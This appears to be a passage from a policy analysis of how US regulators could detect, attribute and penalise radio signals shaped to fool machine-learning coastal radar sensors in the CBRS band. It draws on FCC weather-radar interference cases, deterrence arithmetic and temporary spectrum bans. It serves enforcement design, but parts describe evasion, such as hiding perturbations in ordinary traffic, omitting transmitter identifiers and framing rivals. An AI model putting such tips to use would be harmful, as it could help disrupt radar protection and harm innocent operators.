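A licensed base station that shapes its own signal to mislead a sensor is much harder to charge. The CBRS rules limit a station's power, its leakage into other channels and the ratio of its peak power to its average. Nothing in the June 2026 text published by eCFR addresses a signal shaped to fool a sensor, so the FCC would have to rely on a more general rule:

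- Minimum power: CBRS devices may use only the power they need for successful operation. A perturbation carries no data, so its power is arguably unnecessary. The operator could avoid this argument by choosing when and on which frequencies to send ordinary data, so that the misleading pattern costs no extra power.
- Certification: the FCC's *TDWR and U-NII Devices* (2012), an advisory about 5 GHz equipment, warns that a device loses its certification if someone modifies it beyond the certified configuration. Custom software that generates perturbations would probably count as such a change in CBRS too. A pattern made with the station's normal settings might not.
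- Wilful interference: section 333 protects radio communications, but a coastal sensor only listens. Misleading it may not interfere with any communication of its own.

The argument under section 333 is stronger if a ship's radar then suffers interference. The section covers radar, since the FCC applied it to a weather radar in the CMARR case. The attacker's signal would have caused the interference indirectly, by leading the SAS to leave other companies' base stations on. After a false alarm, however, licensees lose their channel because of an instruction from the SAS, and no radio energy disrupts their signals. The FCC's rules for unlicensed devices define harmful interference partly as an emission that "obstructs or repeatedly interrupts" a radio service. A court could read that to include an interruption ordered by a SAS or limit it to direct effects on a receiver.

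A case against the hotel company Marriott offers some support for charging someone over a signal's content. Marriott agreed in 2014 to pay $600,000 after staff at a Nashville hotel used Wi-Fi equipment to disconnect guests from their own hotspots. The FCC treated this as wilful interference, even though the equipment sent valid-looking messages rather than noise. The support is limited because those messages cut off the guests' communications directly.

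The FCC can also add charges once it finds any breach. In a case against the internet provider Towerstream, it reasoned that interference broke a condition of unlicensed operation, so the company needed a licence and was also guilty of operating without one. CommLawBlog's *FCC Works Its Will on the WISP* (2013) objected that no such licence existed for Towerstream to obtain. The FCC could try the same reasoning against a General Authorized Access user, who has no individual licence either, but it would first have to show that the shaped signal broke a rule.

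The FCC could remove most of this uncertainty by banning any transmission designed to mislead an approved sensor, at any power. It would then have to prove the signal's purpose instead of stretching rules about power and interference.

### An operator who alters its own sensor

An operator that secretly raises a sensor's detection threshold most clearly violates section 96.67, which requires accurate detection. Sections 301 and 302 fit poorly because the operator transmits nothing. The FCC could fine the operator for wilfully violating section 96.67 and, at its discretion, withdraw the ESC's approval. If the operator also lied to the FCC about the threshold, it could face a criminal charge for making false statements.

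Revocation is a severe penalty, but it would be awkward to carry out because the stronger base stations depend on an approved ESC. Withdrawing one operator's approval could shut down thousands of stations whose owners did nothing wrong, unless another company's sensors covered the same water. A dishonest operator might therefore reasonably expect a milder sanction. Instead of revoking approval, the FCC could require attestation of the sensor's settings or put an independent engineer in charge of them.

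### Fines and juries

The Supreme Court ruled eight to one on June 4, 2026, that the FCC may continue to issue fines without a jury because they are not binding. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that a company that refuses to pay owes nothing until the Justice Department sues and wins, and that the company can demand a jury trial in which the FCC's findings carry no weight. The department has five years to sue, and no interest accrues in the meantime. Until the company pays or loses in court, the FCC may not hold the fine against it in other proceedings.

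The Congressional Research Service expects that more companies may now refuse to pay, although a trial is expensive and may damage their reputation. A perturbation case would be harder to present than most because the jury would have to understand how a faint signal changed a neural network's output, and the best evidence might be a recording of a naval radar that the government wants to keep secret.

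### The weather-radar cases

The closest precedent is a series of cases involving radars that detect wind shear near airports. These radars operate between 5600 and 5650 MHz, where outdoor internet equipment must follow the same radar-avoidance rules as 5 GHz Wi-Fi routers.

In early 2009 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) learned of interference to several of the radars. *Case Study* (Carroll, Sanders and colleagues, 2010) describes how engineers traced it in San Juan, Puerto Rico. The radar's display had blacked-out strips in ten directions. The engineers measured the unwanted signals at several points in the radar's receiver to identify them. They then searched towers and rooftops with a local FCC agent and found radar-avoiding devices from several manufacturers. Some devices had failed to detect the radar, so interference alone did not prove that an owner had switched the detection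 off.

The 2013 CMARR case shows how investigators can link interference to a particular transmitter. An FCC agent warned the owner on November 6 about a device on one San Juan rooftop. A week later, the agent found another signal on the radar's frequency, from the direction the FAA had reported, and traced it to the roof of a car-parts shop. The signal was gone when the agent inspected the roof at about 3:15 pm on November 18. The owner said someone had retuned the transmitter minutes earlier, and FAA records showed the interference had stopped between 3:10 and 3:22.

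The FCC proposed fining CMARR $25,000. The standard fines were $7,000 for interference and $10,000 for unlicensed operation, and the FCC added $8,000 because CMARR had ignored a warning and endangered public safety.

Investigators have also switched a suspect transmitter off and on to see whether the interference stops and returns. According to TV Technology's *FCC Cites Skybeam for FAA 5 GHz Radar Interference*, FCC agents confirmed a source near Denver this way in 2011, a day after direction finding had led them to the tower. Skybeam's equipment was not authorised for the radar's frequency.

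Later cases in San Juan involved companies that had turned off radar avoidance on their devices. The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2020) fined Boom Solutions $25,000 for running two of these devices, which FCC staff had observed in November 2018, almost 16 months earlier. Boom Solutions had since fixed the problem, but the FCC does not reduce fines for repairs made after enforcement starts. The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2019) imposed the same fine on WinPR, which never replied to the charges. Later in 2020, another San Juan provider received a $25,000 fine for breaking the 5 GHz rules, according to the FCC's *WiFi Services Caribbean, Inc., San Juan, Puerto Rico*.

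Towerstream's case involved larger sums but took longer. The FCC told the company in 2009 that it was interfering with radars at six airports, and Towerstream gave detailed assurances that it had fixed the problem. In 2012 the FCC found interference at three airports in New York and Florida. It proposed fining the company $202,000 for thirteen violations, with $16,000 each for twelve of them and $10,000 for the other.

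Towerstream and the FCC settled in 2016, seven years after the first warning. CommLawBlog's *FCC Works Its Will on the WISP, Part II* (2016) reports that Towerstream paid $40,000 and would owe the remaining $162,000 if it caused the same kind of interference within three years. But the FCC's *Towerstream Corporation* summarises the settlement as a $25,000 penalty with $202,000 suspended. By either account, the company paid at most a fifth of the original fine.

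These cases show that the FCC can find and fine companies that disable radar avoidance. They are weaker evidence that the fines deter others. Providers in San Juan were still interfering with the same radar nearly ten years after the first investigation, although nobody knows how many more would have done so without the fines.

### From a wrong answer to a culprit

Operators of the weather radars could see both the interference and its direction, and many of the transmitters stayed on a rooftop for days. Investigators of an attack on a coastal sensor might not be able to see the interference or where it came from, and the transmitter might not stay in one place that long.

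Investigators would first have to notice the error, which is hard because a false alarm looks like the detection of a real ship. After a missed detection, the ship's crew would trace the interference to base stations that had permission to transmit. Investigators would then have to ask why the sensor missed the radar and look for another signal, which may have ended hours earlier. They would need the sensor's raw samples, which the operator may have had to delete.

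Finding a weak, brief transmission is also difficult. Carroll and colleagues give the San Juan radar's beam as 0.55 degrees wide, so at 15 km a bearing from it narrows the search to a strip about 144 metres across. Such a narrow beam requires a large dish. A portable direction finder with an error of 5 degrees would miss by 1.3 km at the same distance.

Investigators can also compare when the signal reached several synchronised receivers by sliding one recording along another until the two match best. Suppose a 10 MHz-wide signal lasts a millisecond and reaches two receivers at a tenth of the noise power. Each recording then has about 10,000 independent samples, and the true match is about nine times as strong as a typical random one. Noise limits the accuracy to a metre or two of path difference, though echoes and clock errors can easily add tens of metres. If the signal lasts only 10 microseconds,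 each recording has about 100 samples, and the true match is weaker than a typical random one. Investigators could combine many short bursts if the attacker repeated them.

Even a perfect measurement from two receivers only places the transmitter somewhere along a curve, so a third receiver or a bearing is needed to locate it. A transmitter on a boat travelling at 20 knots can be 37 km away an hour later.

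Even when a transmission has been traced to a location, several devices there may be possible sources. Bustamante and colleagues describe a way to tell them apart by embedding an identifier in each transmitter's waveform. The identifier can be hard to read because the monitoring receiver may know little about the signal's format, the signal may be very faint, and several transmissions may overlap. They propose paying ordinary users to let their radios help with the monitoring, because a network of dedicated monitors would be prohibitively expensive. Identifiers would help find a malfunctioning device, but an attacker could leave the identifier out.

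Investigators could also use neural networks that recognise transmitters by their hardware flaws, but an attacker can frame a particular device. Ma and colleagues found that an attacker with full knowledge of such a network could make it attribute up to 98.9% of packets to a chosen device. As in their other tests, they did not transmit the perturbation, so the success rate over the air could be much lower. The finding is still a good reason not to punish anyone based on a hardware match alone.

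Accidental errors also matter when there are many candidates. Suppose a network wrongly matches a signal to any given innocent device 1% of the time, and 500 base stations are near enough to be the source. The network would then match the signal to about five innocent stations as well as the real source. If the attack were still under way, briefly switching off each of the six in turn would provide better evidence.

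Proof of intent to mislead the sensor may not be necessary if the transmitter was unlicensed, because transmitting deliberately is enough. Intent matters much more for a licensed station, since an ordinary phone signal can confuse a learned sensor by accident. The best evidence of intent would be files or messages that show someone preparing the attack.

The recorded signal could also help investigators detect manipulation. In the linear model with 512 input numbers, the correlation between a random signal and the model's weights is typically about 0.04. A correlation of 0.3 would be almost seven times that size, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. Phone signals are not random, so investigators would have to compare the result with recordings of normal traffic. They would also need the exact model the sensor was running at the time. A strong match would show that the signal suited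 that model, but not who designed the signal.

### How large would a penalty have to be?

A simple calculation shows why small fines may not deter manipulation. It assumes that a company weighs only money. If cheating gains G and the company pays a penalty F with probability p, cheating loses money on average when

pF > G

Suppose that cheating earns $50,000 and investigators catch it 5% of the time. To deter cheating, the penalty must exceed $50,000 / 0.05, or $1 million. If the Justice Department collects the fine in only half of those cases, the probability of paying falls to 2.5% and the penalty must exceed $2 million.

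If the chance of being fined is 5%, as originally assumed, a $25,000 fine would deter only cheating that gained less than $1,250. Next TV's *FCC Cites WISPs for Alleged Interference with Weather Systems* reports that $25,000 was the most the FCC's Enforcement Bureau could impose for the offences it charged in San Juan in 2019. The $202,000 fine proposed for Towerstream would deter cheating that gained up to about $10,000.

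The comparison with the weather-radar fines is somewhat unfair, because a transmitter that runs for months on a rooftop is much easier to catch than a brief perturbation. Companies also fear legal costs, bad publicity and the loss of customers. The FCC's 2012 advisory warns that offenders may lose their equipment or go to prison, which could deter someone who would treat a fine as a business expense, though none of these consequences is likely to deter a hostile navy.

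Raising the chance of detection reduces the penalty needed. If investigators caught 25% of cheating, a penalty just above $200,000 would be enough in the same example. Sealed sensor logs and comparisons between sites could therefore deter cheating as much as a fivefold increase in fines.

### Faster sanctions and framed users

A SAS can act much sooner than a court. It can order a base station to stop transmitting, and the station must do so within 60 seconds. Researchers have studied temporary bans of this kind for users caught cheating, calling them "spectrum jails". *Fundamental Limits on Ex-Post Enforcement and Implications for Spectrum Rights* (2017) describes them as a light-handed punishment after the fact.

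To deter cheating, a ban has to last long enough that its expected cost exceeds the gain. If a day off the air costs a company $10,000 and investigators catch 5% of cheating, a ban would have to exceed 100 days to deter the company from cheating for $50,000. If faster investigations caught 20%, the ban would only have to exceed 25 days. Bans have no effect on an unlicensed transmitter, which isn't controlled by a SAS.

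The CBRS rules require every SAS to follow the FCC's enforcement instructions and to deal promptly with interference that incumbents report. They set out no procedure for banning a user merely suspected of misleading a sensor. The company that runs the SAS may also run the sensor, and could prefer to blame a user for its own error. An independent body would have to review such bans quickly.

The main danger of acting quickly is that an attacker could frame someone else. A company that wanted a rival off the air could copy the rival's waveform, transmit from near the rival's base station and let the sensor operator report an attack. The company could then clear the channel without imitating an incumbent. This would be easier if the SAS accepted weaker evidence.

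One way to limit the harm is to require less evidence for a short suspension of one station than for a long ban or a fine. The suspension would also test whether the station was the source, since a suspicious signal that continued after the station stopped must have come from somewhere else. A careful imitator would stop at the same time, so investigators should switch the station off and on at random moments and record the signal closely. The imitator would have to detect each change before copying it, and the recording could reveal a delay of even a few microseconds.
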